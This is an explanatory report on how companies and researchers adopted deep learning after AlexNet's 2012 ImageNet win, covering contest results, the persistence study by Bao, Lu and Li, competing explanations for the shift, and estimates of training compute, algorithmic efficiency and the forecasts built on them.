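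The size of the improvements better explains when companies adopted deep learning. John Platt, who managed machine learning groups at Microsoft Research, told Communications of the ACM that a clever new idea in speech recognition typically reduced errors by 2 to 5%. Deep networks had reduced them by about 30%. Companies could check such claims on their own data, as Google did with its photographs, and add the network to a product they already ran. Hinton told Mitchell that companies already knew the method worked for speech, and that seeing it work for images convinced them it was not a trick that worked in only one field.

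The shortage of specialists probably did more to raise prices than to speed up products. Hinton recalls that only a few people besides himself, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber had believed in neural networks, and that nobody at Stanford had. He exaggerates, since Andrew Ng's group was there, but specialists were still few.

Some evidence also suggests that a large company could manage with few experts. In his June 2013 slides, Vanhoucke observes that engineers with lots of data can "predictably hit good performance" without much tuning of the settings. Google's image team had evidently trained a network like AlexNet. However, a company could not get researchers' next ideas from their published papers, and hiring the researchers also kept them from its rivals. Microsoft had Li Deng, Dong Yu and its own working speech system, which may be one reason it twice decided that the price was too high.

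### What had reached the public by the end of 2013

| System | Status at the end of 2013 |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition on Android phones | In use since summer 2012 |
| Microsoft's search of recorded speech | Sold to organisations since 2012 |
| Google+ photo search | In use since May 2013 |
| word2vec and the Berkeley group's copy of AlexNet | Free software for programmers and researchers |
| Google's voicemail transcription | Still used Gaussian mixtures |
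| Microsoft's spoken translation | Shown on stage in Tianjin |
| Speech synthesis with deep networks | Research at Google |
| Drug activity, object detection, Atari games | Contests and research papers |

Measured by the number of people using it, Android's speech recognition alone would count as wide use, but the consumer products in the table did only two tasks, turning speech into text and labeling photographs. Vanhoucke's slides, written to promote the methods, end with a list of places where rectified units and dropout had worked. The list includes speech recognition and photo search, but the other entries are molecular activity, salary prediction and a set of conference challenges, none of them a consumer product.

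The working products still had clear gaps. Vanhoucke says accents, children's voices and changing background noise were becoming a very significant factor in the accuracy of speech recognition. Photo search could recognize 1,100 categories, far fewer than the 30,000 kinds of object in the estimate that had inspired ImageNet.

The largest gap was in language. Hinton says that neither he nor the companies bidding for his group realised that deep networks would also work for language. He dates the change to about a year after he joined Google, when researchers there and in Montreal developed networks that could translate between languages.

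## How researchers changed course

Companies could adopt deep learning by hiring a specialist or buying a start-up, but a vision researcher who had spent ten years refining hand-engineered features had to decide whether to give them up. The ImageNet contest is the clearest record of how quickly researchers did so, because most teams described their methods.

### From one team to nearly all

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
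|---|---|---|---|
| Teams in the classification task | 6 | 18 | – |
| Teams using convolutional networks | 1 | 16 | "almost all" |
| Entries using them | 2 of 16 | 50 of 59 | – |
| Best top-5 error, contest images only | 16.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% |

The counts for the first two years come from the entry descriptions in ImageNet's 2012 list and its *Results of ILSVRC2013*. They include every team that used a convolutional network in at least one entry. For 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues give no exact figure but report that almost all of the 36 teams across all tasks built on such networks. The contest was also growing, and drew 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined.

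The 2013 winner was Clarifai, the company of Matthew Zeiler, a former New York University student. Its error rate of 11.7% was 29% lower than Toronto's, and adding a network trained on 5,000 categories reduced it to 11.2%. Zeiler's network had 65 million parameters, about as many as AlexNet, and trained for ten days on one graphics card. He chose its design using a technique for visualizing how the network worked, which partly answered the complaint in Florence that nobody could see inside such a network.

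Three of the groups that had lost to Toronto competed again in 2013. Amsterdam switched to convolutional networks and cut its error from 29.6% to 14.3%. Oxford combined a convolutional network with a layered version of its Fisher vectors and cut its error from 27.0% to 15.2%. The Tokyo group kept its Fisher vectors and improved from 26.2% to 24.4%.

Sceptics had also doubted that other groups could repeat Toronto's result, but nine teams beat its error rate of 16.4% within 13 months. Using a convolutional network did not guarantee a good score, however. Three of the 16 teams with networks did worse than a system from the National University of Singapore that used only hand-engineered features. That system got 22.4% wrong, nearly four percentage points better than the best such system a year earlier.

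In object detection, the change came a year later. The Amsterdam team won the 2013 detection task by scoring boxes with hand-designed colour features, and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. The Toronto team's detection networks reached about half of the Amsterdam team's average precision.

The field as a whole had probably changed less than these counts suggest, because after 2012 a laboratory that used only Fisher vectors had little reason to enter a contest it expected to lose.

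### Peer review and a new conference

Neural network researchers had long complained that reviewers judged their work by the wrong standard. The loss of a support vector machine is convex, or shaped like a single bowl, which guarantees that training can find the lowest point. One French researcher told Cardon and colleagues that for years reviewers had objected to every submission because neural networks were "not convex".

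LeCun called this attitude "convexitis". In 2007, after the NIPS conference rejected the group's papers, the group took participants to a Vancouver hotel for its own meeting. LeCun gave a talk there titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" He argued that if experiments keep showing something the theory cannot guarantee, the theory is a poor fit.

In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), devoted to deep learning. It posted submissions and their reviews online for anyone to read.

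Bao, Lu and Li (2026) point out in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* that many of ICLR's founders were already central contributors to NIPS and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, which had published much of the work that deep learning built on. Another of the French interviewees exaggerates in saying that nobody could publish a neural network paper before 2010. Of the 5,359 established researchers in Bao, Lu and Li's study, only 65 submitted a paper to the first ICLR, but they accounted for about two-thirds of the submissions and over three-quarters of the accepted papers.

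The older conferences, NIPS and ICML, soon moved the same way. Bao and colleagues used the most distinctive words in each abstract to identify the 50 topics that most set ICLR apart in its first decade. Those topics became steadily more common at both older conferences, while machine learning papers published elsewhere became less similar to ICLR's in subject over the same period.

### Borrowed code

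Without existing software, a researcher who wanted to train a deep network had to derive the gradients for every layer and then program a graphics card to compute them. With Theano, a free library from Bengio's group in Montreal, the researcher wrote the network and its loss as formulas. Theano then used the chain rule to derive the gradients and generated code for the card, so replacing tanh units with rectified ones meant changing one formula.

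Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet was less flexible, but it already contained the kinds of layer that AlexNet used. The free code saved months of programming, though the results of the 2013 entries still depended on how well teams used it. A research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security used cuda-convnet to train a network with 35 million parameters in two days on one card, and got 26.2% of the photographs wrong. The Singapore team, which thanked Krizhevsky for sharing the core code, lowered its error rate to 13.0% by building larger networks and combining them with its older classifiers.

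The Berkeley group behind DeCAF entered the contest mainly to advertise its software. Its entry, a plain copy of AlexNet, had an error of 19.2%, compared with 18.2% for one of Toronto's networks. The group attributed the difference to leaving out the random colour changes. Yangqing Jia, a member of the group, then wrote Caffe, a faster successor to DeCAF. Three of the 2014 teams listed by Russakovsky and colleagues cite a 2013 work by Jia, almost certainly Caffe. These teams had errors between 16.0% and 17.6%, so teams using free software could now roughly match the winning score from two years earlier.

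The equipment was also affordable. Clarifai, IBM and teams from Amsterdam and a Beijing university trained each of their networks on a single graphics card. Those that reported a training time took a week or more. Andrew Howard, a consultant working alone, came fourth among the 18 teams with an error rate of 13.6%.

### Who moved, and who stayed

Bao and colleagues studied what became of researchers who had built careers on other methods, which the contest results don't show. They tracked 20 years of NIPS and ICML papers, up to 2022, by 5,359 researchers who had each published at least one paper at either conference between 2003 and 2012. On average, these researchers had been publishing for more than a decade when deep learning took off.

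For each researcher and year, the study gives a persistence score, which measures how closely the new papers resemble the person's earlier ones:

1. A program called SPECTER2 turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers. Papers with similar content get similar lists, even if their wording differs.
2. If someone has 20 earlier papers and two new ones, draw two of the 20 at random, so that the comparison is between equal numbers of papers.
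3. Measure the similarity, repeat the draw 1,000 times and take the average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The average score was 41. Bao and colleagues then compared persistence with the number of papers a researcher published that year and with the papers' citation rank, from 0 to 100, among all papers at the same conference that year.

The study found no clear link between persistence and citations before 2013. From 2013 on, a persistence score 10 points higher went with a citation rank 1.8 points lower, but also with about 0.28 more papers a year. The difference in citation rank was close to zero until 2015, so a researcher who ignored AlexNet in 2013 had little immediate reason to reconsider. The difference then grew, reaching 2.8 points by 2022.

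Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful scientists adapted more slowly. Their evidence is stronger for output than for reputation. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score about three points higher, while moving from the bottom of the citation ranking to the top was associated with an increase of only 1.5 points. Researchers who worked with long-standing collaborators also changed less. But this part of the analysis covers all 20 years and compares each researcher with themselves in different years. It shows that researchers tend to stay on course after a productive year, which is weaker evidence that the field's leading figures were slow to take up deep learning.

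### What the study can say about cause

Comparing researchers with themselves rules out fixed differences, such as talent, as the reason for the citation penalty. Changes over time could still affect the comparison, such as the arrival of a gifted new student who might bring both a new subject and a better paper.

Bao and colleagues checked several other explanations. One was that persistent researchers lost citations because their topics went out of fashion. When they compared papers only with others on the same topic from the same year, the citation penalty shrank by about a fifth, so fashion seems to explain a small part of it.

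Researchers who left are harder to account for. The number from the group who published at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. The penalty becomes slightly larger if Bao and colleagues assume that those who left would have kept their earlier citation rank, and disappears if they count them all as having no impact. They consider the second assumption extreme, since people who left for other conferences or for companies may still have done influential work.

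The strictest comparison paired 926 persistent researchers with 926 less persistent ones who had similar records before 2013, and it gave the weakest result. The persistent group's citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that chance could easily produce. Bao and colleagues say that none of their methods identifies a causal effect.

The persistence score also counts a move to any new subject as change, not only a move to deep learning. Someone who dropped support vector machines for another unfashionable subject counts as adaptable, and someone who had kept working on neural networks since the 1990s counts as persistent. The study is good evidence that researchers who kept to their old subjects published more papers and, in time, received fewer citations per paper. It is much weaker evidence of what any one of them would have gained by switching to deep learning.

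### Why did this result persuade people?

*Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) gives the two usual reasons for the success of convolutional networks, labelled data and graphics cards. These explain how the networks won, but other writers have asked why researchers chose this kind of success as the one that mattered.

In the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She cites backpropagation and convolutional networks, which succeeded only decades after their invention, when researchers could run them on graphics cards.

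But researchers using other methods had access to the same graphics cards. The Amsterdam team won the 2011 contest for locating objects with a support vector machine trained on one. Hooker's argument therefore holds only if the cards helped neural networks more than they helped other methods, which is likely, though the contest did not measure it.

Schmidhuber's complaints had raised the question of why his group's earlier contest wins affected the field so much less than AlexNet's win did. Dotan and Milli (2020) answer in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that ImageNet also changed what researchers meant by progress. Suppose one method does better with 1,000 examples and another with a million. A contest with a million examples makes the second look superior, although a hospital with 1,000 scans should prefer the first. Researchers who then adopt the second method collect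 more data and build better software for it, which gives it a larger advantage in the next comparison.

In their view, such choices also carry political values. Methods that need expensive computers and huge datasets use more energy, create pressure to collect personal data and give power to the companies that own the computers and data. A contest scored only on accuracy doesn't measure these effects.

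Their evidence consists of one case history and remarks by people who took part, and some results from 2012 and 2013 don't fit their argument well. Deep networks beat random forests on most of Merck's drug datasets, some of which had only about 2,000 molecules. ImageNet didn't favour networks from the start, since entries using hand-engineered features won its first two contests. The concern about power also fits later years better than 2013, when a consultant working alone could come fourth. Their more general point still holds, because accuracy on a large dataset was only one of several things researchers could have chosen to reward.

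Cardon and colleagues go further back, to a rivalry between two traditions. In their account, symbolic AI, which programmed computers with explicit rules, pushed neural networks aside in the 1960s, and a small group kept working on them until they could return. They argue that this group won by changing how methods were judged. It had been losing on mathematical elegance, so it brought in "a new referee", which was success at prediction on large amounts of real data. Internet companies could supply that data.

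They support this with interviews and citation records. Among the 100 authors cited most often in 27,656 publications on artificial intelligence, the two traditions form separate clusters. But the citation records also show neural network research overtaking symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, when the interviewees remember their worst years. The search terms probably matched many engineering papers that used small neural networks and were unconnected to Hinton's circle. By 2012, neural networks were competing mainly with support vector machines, which also learned from examples, rather than with symbolic AI.

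*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a 2024 paper by the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson, traces the practice of judging AI research by scores on shared test sets to the late 1980s. It draws on interviews and computational analysis. American government funders, disappointed with AI, had begun to demand measurable progress on these tests. Koch and Peterson argue that the whole field could therefore change direction quickly when deep learning arrived, because everyone already accepted the same scores. They add that the system later discouraged researchers from exploring alternatives.

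The events of 2012 fit the timing in Koch and Peterson's account better than that in the other two. Speech researchers had compared phone error rates on TIMIT for years before Hinton's students used it. All six teams in the 2012 ImageNet contest, including the five that relied on hand-engineered features, had agreed before seeing any results that error rate would determine the ranking.

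## What later measurements say about the pace

Contest entries and publication records show how quickly researchers changed their methods. Since 2018, several groups have also measured the field's pace by estimating training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Because the unit is the same for every system, researchers can compare a digit reader with a Go program, which they can't do using error rates.

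### Counting AlexNet's operations

Few papers from the period reported training compute, so analysts have to reconstruct it. In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez described two ways of doing this and applied both to AlexNet.

The first is to count. Running one photograph through AlexNet takes about 725 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, or 1.45 billion operations. Backpropagation costs about twice as much again, so the full training run took

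1.45 billion × 3 × 1.2 million photographs × 90 passes = 4.7 × 10^17 operations.

OpenAI reports the same total. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) separately counts 1.42 billion operations for one photograph. Using that count would lower the total by 2%.

The second method starts from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. Programs never reach the peak, so OpenAI assumed from experience that this one achieved a third of it:

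2 cards × 1.58 trillion × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10^17 operations.

The close agreement is partly luck. OpenAI warns that the hardware method can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The amount of computation used to train Google's 16,000-core network from the same year is less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI systems, estimates it at 6.0 × 10^17 operations, slightly more than AlexNet. That would fit ten passes through the 10 million video frames, at six operations for each of the billion weights. The hardware method gives 7 × 10^18, about twelve times as much. This estimate covers the three days that Le and colleagues used the cluster, and assumes that each core had a peak speed of 10 billion operations a second and achieved 17% of it, OpenAI's usual assumption for ordinary processors.

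Much of that gap may be waste, because the machines in Google's cluster spent a lot of their time waiting for one another. If Epoch AI's figure is roughly right, Google's thousand machines did about as much useful arithmetic as the two graphics cards in Krizhevsky's bedroom.

### Doubling every three months or every six

Amodei and Hernandez fitted a trend to 15 well-known systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. An addendum covering older systems gave a doubling time of about two years between 1959 and 2012.

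In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 and found slower growth after the change. The table compares their results with OpenAI's and two newer estimates from Epoch AI.

| Study | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
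| Sevilla and colleagues | 19, all sizes | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72, without the very largest | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 of the very largest | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | 428 notable systems | 2010–2025 | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows by a factor of about 200,000 over five years, compared with about 1,500 if it doubles every 5.7 months.

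The end date explains far more of the difference from OpenAI's estimate than the start date does. When Sevilla and colleagues moved the start from 2010 to 2012, the doubling time for all their systems barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.7 months. But from September 2012 to December 2017, nearly the same period as OpenAI's study, training compute in their larger sample doubled every 3.7 months.

From then until early 2022 it doubled every 4.5 months. The trend for the whole period is slower than the trend for either part because the second fitted line begins at about 5 × 10^19 operations, well below the end of the first at about 10^21. A few very large systems, notably DeepMind's Go programs, had pulled up the end of the first line.

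Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat such systems as a separate group. Large companies began building them in late 2015, with much bigger budgets. Without these systems, the doubling time for OpenAI's period rises from 3.7 to 4.5 months. But the researchers picked out the large systems by eye and chose a numerical cut-off afterwards, and they are not confident that the two groups are distinct.

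The amount of compute used by individual systems is uncertain too. Amodei and Hernandez estimated that compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017, which implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI's table now gives 6.5 × 10^20, less than a two-hundredth of that. With the lower figure, compute grew only about 1,400-fold between the two systems and doubled every 5.8 months. In the same table, however, compute doubled every 3.5 months between AlexNet and Google's translation system of September 2016. A trend based on a few famous systems therefore depends heavily on which ones are chosen.

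Estimates from larger samples agree more closely. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI tried several definitions of an important system and recommended an estimate of 4 to 5 times a year for growth in training compute. For systems that ranked among the ten largest at their release, training compute grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, though more slowly after about 2018. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, gives a rate of 5 times a year for the leading language models since 2020. The evidence for a doubling time of five to six months is now much stronger than the evidence for 3.4 months.

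### Did the era begin in 2010 or 2012?

These trend lines do not establish the date of the change. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump between the slow period and the fast one, and only seven of the systems they studied date from 2010 and 2011. Assigning those seven to the old trend or the new one hardly affects the slope of either.

They chose 2010 on historical grounds. In their view, AlexNet is considered the beginning because it was large, trained on graphics cards and beat older methods by a wide margin, but earlier systems already had each of these features. The Stanford network of 2009 had more weights than AlexNet, and the Lugano group had trained networks with up to nine hidden layers. Neural networks had also set records before 2012 on handwritten digits, on traffic signs and, with a recurrent language model from 2010, on a test of text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Speech laboratories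 had adopted deep networks between 2009 and early 2012.

The time networks spent on graphics cards gives some further support. The best Lugano digit network of 2010 took 4.8 days on one card, and the traffic-sign committee of 2011 took about six card-days. The committee of 35 digit networks took 20 card-days, while one run of AlexNet took 11. The cards differed in speed, so the comparison is rough, but AlexNet was clearly not the first network to run for days on a graphics card.

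*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) dates the change to 2012 because AlexNet sparked interest in deep learning that year, after which the compute of leading systems began to climb. OpenAI also starts its modern era in 2012, because few machine learning researchers used graphics cards before then. Most ImageNet teams switched to convolutional networks only after AlexNet won. The date given by Sevilla and colleagues better marks when a few laboratories began to work in the new way, but most others had not followed by 2012.

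### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less

Researchers also learned to get more out of each computing operation. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how little compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. They trained freely available versions of well-known designs on ImageNet and counted the operations each had used by the time it equalled their own copy of AlexNet, which had a top-5 error of 20.9%.

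| Network | Year | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but matched its performance after an eleventh as many passes. By 2019, EfficientNet-B0 could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. If AlexNet's two graphics cards could have run EfficientNet-B0 as efficiently as they ran AlexNet, training would have taken three hours instead of five and a half days. Hernandez and Brown estimate that chips became about 11 times more efficient over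 the same years.

The figure of 44 is sensitive to small decisions. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the learning rate fall more smoothly when training the later networks, which often improved their measured efficiency two- to fourfold, but they did little else to tune those networks for such low accuracy.

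The measurement also begins with AlexNet, so it leaves out the advance that AlexNet made. Including it would require estimating how much compute the Fisher vector systems of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet's error rate, and perhaps no amount would have been enough. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown think 44-fold may be a large underestimate of progress in image classification.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead of retraining anything. They fitted a statistical model to more than a hundred ImageNet systems, in which accuracy depends on the amount of training data and on a quantity called effective compute. Leaving out a constant, its logarithm is

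0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute).

Halving the compute lowers this by 0.154 × 0.693 = 0.107. Better algorithms make up the loss in 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or eight months. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gave an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that the earlier estimate was slower partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Their own figures support this only modestly. They estimate a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on the first guess, which is close to AlexNet's, and 5.4 months for 84%. The halving time falls below a month only at 88%, near the limit of what any system could do. They also suggest that Hernandez and Brown's retrained networks, including the copy of AlexNet, all benefited from newer software, which seems more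 likely to matter.

They also estimated how much of the improvement came from algorithms, compute and data. Each share depends on the order in which the changes are assumed to happen, so they averaged over every possible order. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 network, algorithms account for 65% of the gain and compute for 35%. For a much larger network that also had far more training data, the shares are 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data. Better algorithms thus seem to have mattered most in the years just after 2012.

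*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether such a rate applies at every scale. The researchers re-examined an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as compute grows. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of an older recurrent network to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

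AlexNet's accuracy is modest by later standards, so the 44-fold saving is weak evidence of the savings in much larger systems. Estimates for those systems vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses rates equivalent to about 2.5-fold for image classification and 2.7-fold for language models.

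### Was the 2012 result a break in the trend?

The answer depends on how one measures progress. These are the best top-5 errors in the ImageNet contest among entries that used only its own training images:

| Year | Error | Fall in percentage points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
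| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |

The 2012 fall in the error rate, 9.4 percentage points, was nearly twice as large as any that followed. In relative terms, 2012 was the first of three years of rapid progress and not the fastest of them. The relative measure is more informative here, because an error rate of 11.7% can fall by another 9.4 points only once. By 2014 the winner's error rate was close to 5.1%, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives as the rate for the better of two people who had tried the task.

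AI Impacts estimated that AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on the measure. The error rates support the middle estimate. At the 9% annual reduction seen before AlexNet, the error would have taken about five years to fall from 25.8% to 16.4%, but it fell that far in one year. AI Impacts was looking for jumps worth more than ten years of earlier progress, so AlexNet did not qualify.

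The earlier trend rests on only two contests, but the results of teams that kept the older methods give some idea of where it was heading. Their best error was 26.2% in 2012 and 22.4% in 2013. The 2013 figure is 13% lower than the 2011 winner's error, a fall of about 7% a year, which is close to the earlier pace. This makes it more likely that the break from the trend was real and came from the change of method, although by 2013 many of the strongest teams had stopped working on the older methods.

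Training compute did not jump in the same way. AlexNet got far better results with an amount of compute that was ordinary for a leading system of its time. In Epoch AI's table, it used about nine times as much as a recurrent language model from September 2010, while growth at the general trend would have multiplied compute by about 18 over two years. It was probably not the largest training run of 2012, since the table puts Google's network slightly higher.

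### Forecasts that begin with AlexNet

Forecasters use these years mainly as the starting point of a trend. If compute has grown steadily since 2012, they can extend the trend and ask what larger systems might do.

Enough time has passed to test this. The largest system in Epoch AI's table is Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations. Starting from AlexNet, the published doubling times would have predicted:

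| Doubling time | Predicted compute in July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 1.8 × 10^31 | 35,000 times too high |
| 5.7 months | 5.9 × 10^25 | about 9 times too low |

In 2022, Lohn and Musser concluded that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties. They were right about that rate, but compute has still grown about fivefold a year. Between AlexNet and Grok 4, it doubled almost exactly 30 times, or once every 5.1 months on average.

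Epoch AI ran a similar test over a shorter period. Growth of four times a year from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, gives 10^25 operations in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4, released that month, at 2 × 10^25. However, it chose the growth rate with GPT-4 already in the data. With only the systems known before GPT-3, it would have had to choose between about 3 and 7 times a year, depending on which systems it counted.

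The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extrapolates growth of five times a year to 2030, which would give about 3,000 times today's compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency to get an overall rate of at least tenfold a year, which also multiplies the uncertainties. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown similarly multiplied OpenAI's estimate of 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get 7.5 million. If the newer estimate for AlphaGo Zero is right, OpenAI's estimate was much too large.

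Small differences in the fitted slope also lead to large differences in long-range forecasts. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve chosen systems, from AlexNet to the largest expected in 2026, and finds growth of 3.5 times a year. A line through only the first and last systems would give about 4.7 times a year. By 2035, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 15.

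### Famous systems, trial runs and single tests

The results of all these studies depend on which systems they include. OpenAI chose systems that were well known and had used a lot of compute for their time. Epoch AI counts a system as notable if it set a record on a recognised test, had over 1,000 citations, mattered historically or had many users. Neither sample represents typical research. DeepMind's Atari program of December 2013 used about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's compute, and OpenAI lists several other important results from those years that needed little compute.

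Leaving out small experiments changes the trend line's slope only if the omissions are uneven over time. Sevilla and colleagues argue that adding less-cited papers equally from every period would lower the whole line without changing the doubling time. A larger sample would probably be uneven, however, because obscure recent papers are easier to find than obscure old ones. The trend best describes ambitious projects, which are what most forecasters want to track, but it does not show how much compute an ordinary laboratory used in 2012 or uses now.

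The estimates cover only the final training run of a single network and leave out trial runs. Toronto's 16.4% entry averaged the predictions of five networks, and training them took about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, five times the usual figure for AlexNet. Krizhevsky had also spent about a year adjusting the design. Two graphics cards running continuously could have completed about 66 full runs in that time, though nobody recorded how many he did.

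This would not affect the growth rate if every project used the same multiple of its final run's compute on trials. The multiple has probably fallen, since a company cannot repeat a run that fills a data centre for months as often as a student can repeat one that takes a week. But even if it fell from 60 in 2012 to 3 for Grok 4, total compute would have grown by a factor 20 times smaller than final-run compute did, which would lengthen the doubling time only from 5.1 months to 6.0.

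Measures of efficiency and accuracy depend more on the choice of test, because the best-known figures for both come from ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for machine translation fell 61-fold in three years, while the compute needed for image classification fell 44-fold in seven. They also warn that researchers tend to measure progress on problems where they are making progress. The speech results of 2011 and 2012 depended just as heavily on the test, with errors falling much more on Switchboard than on YouTube.
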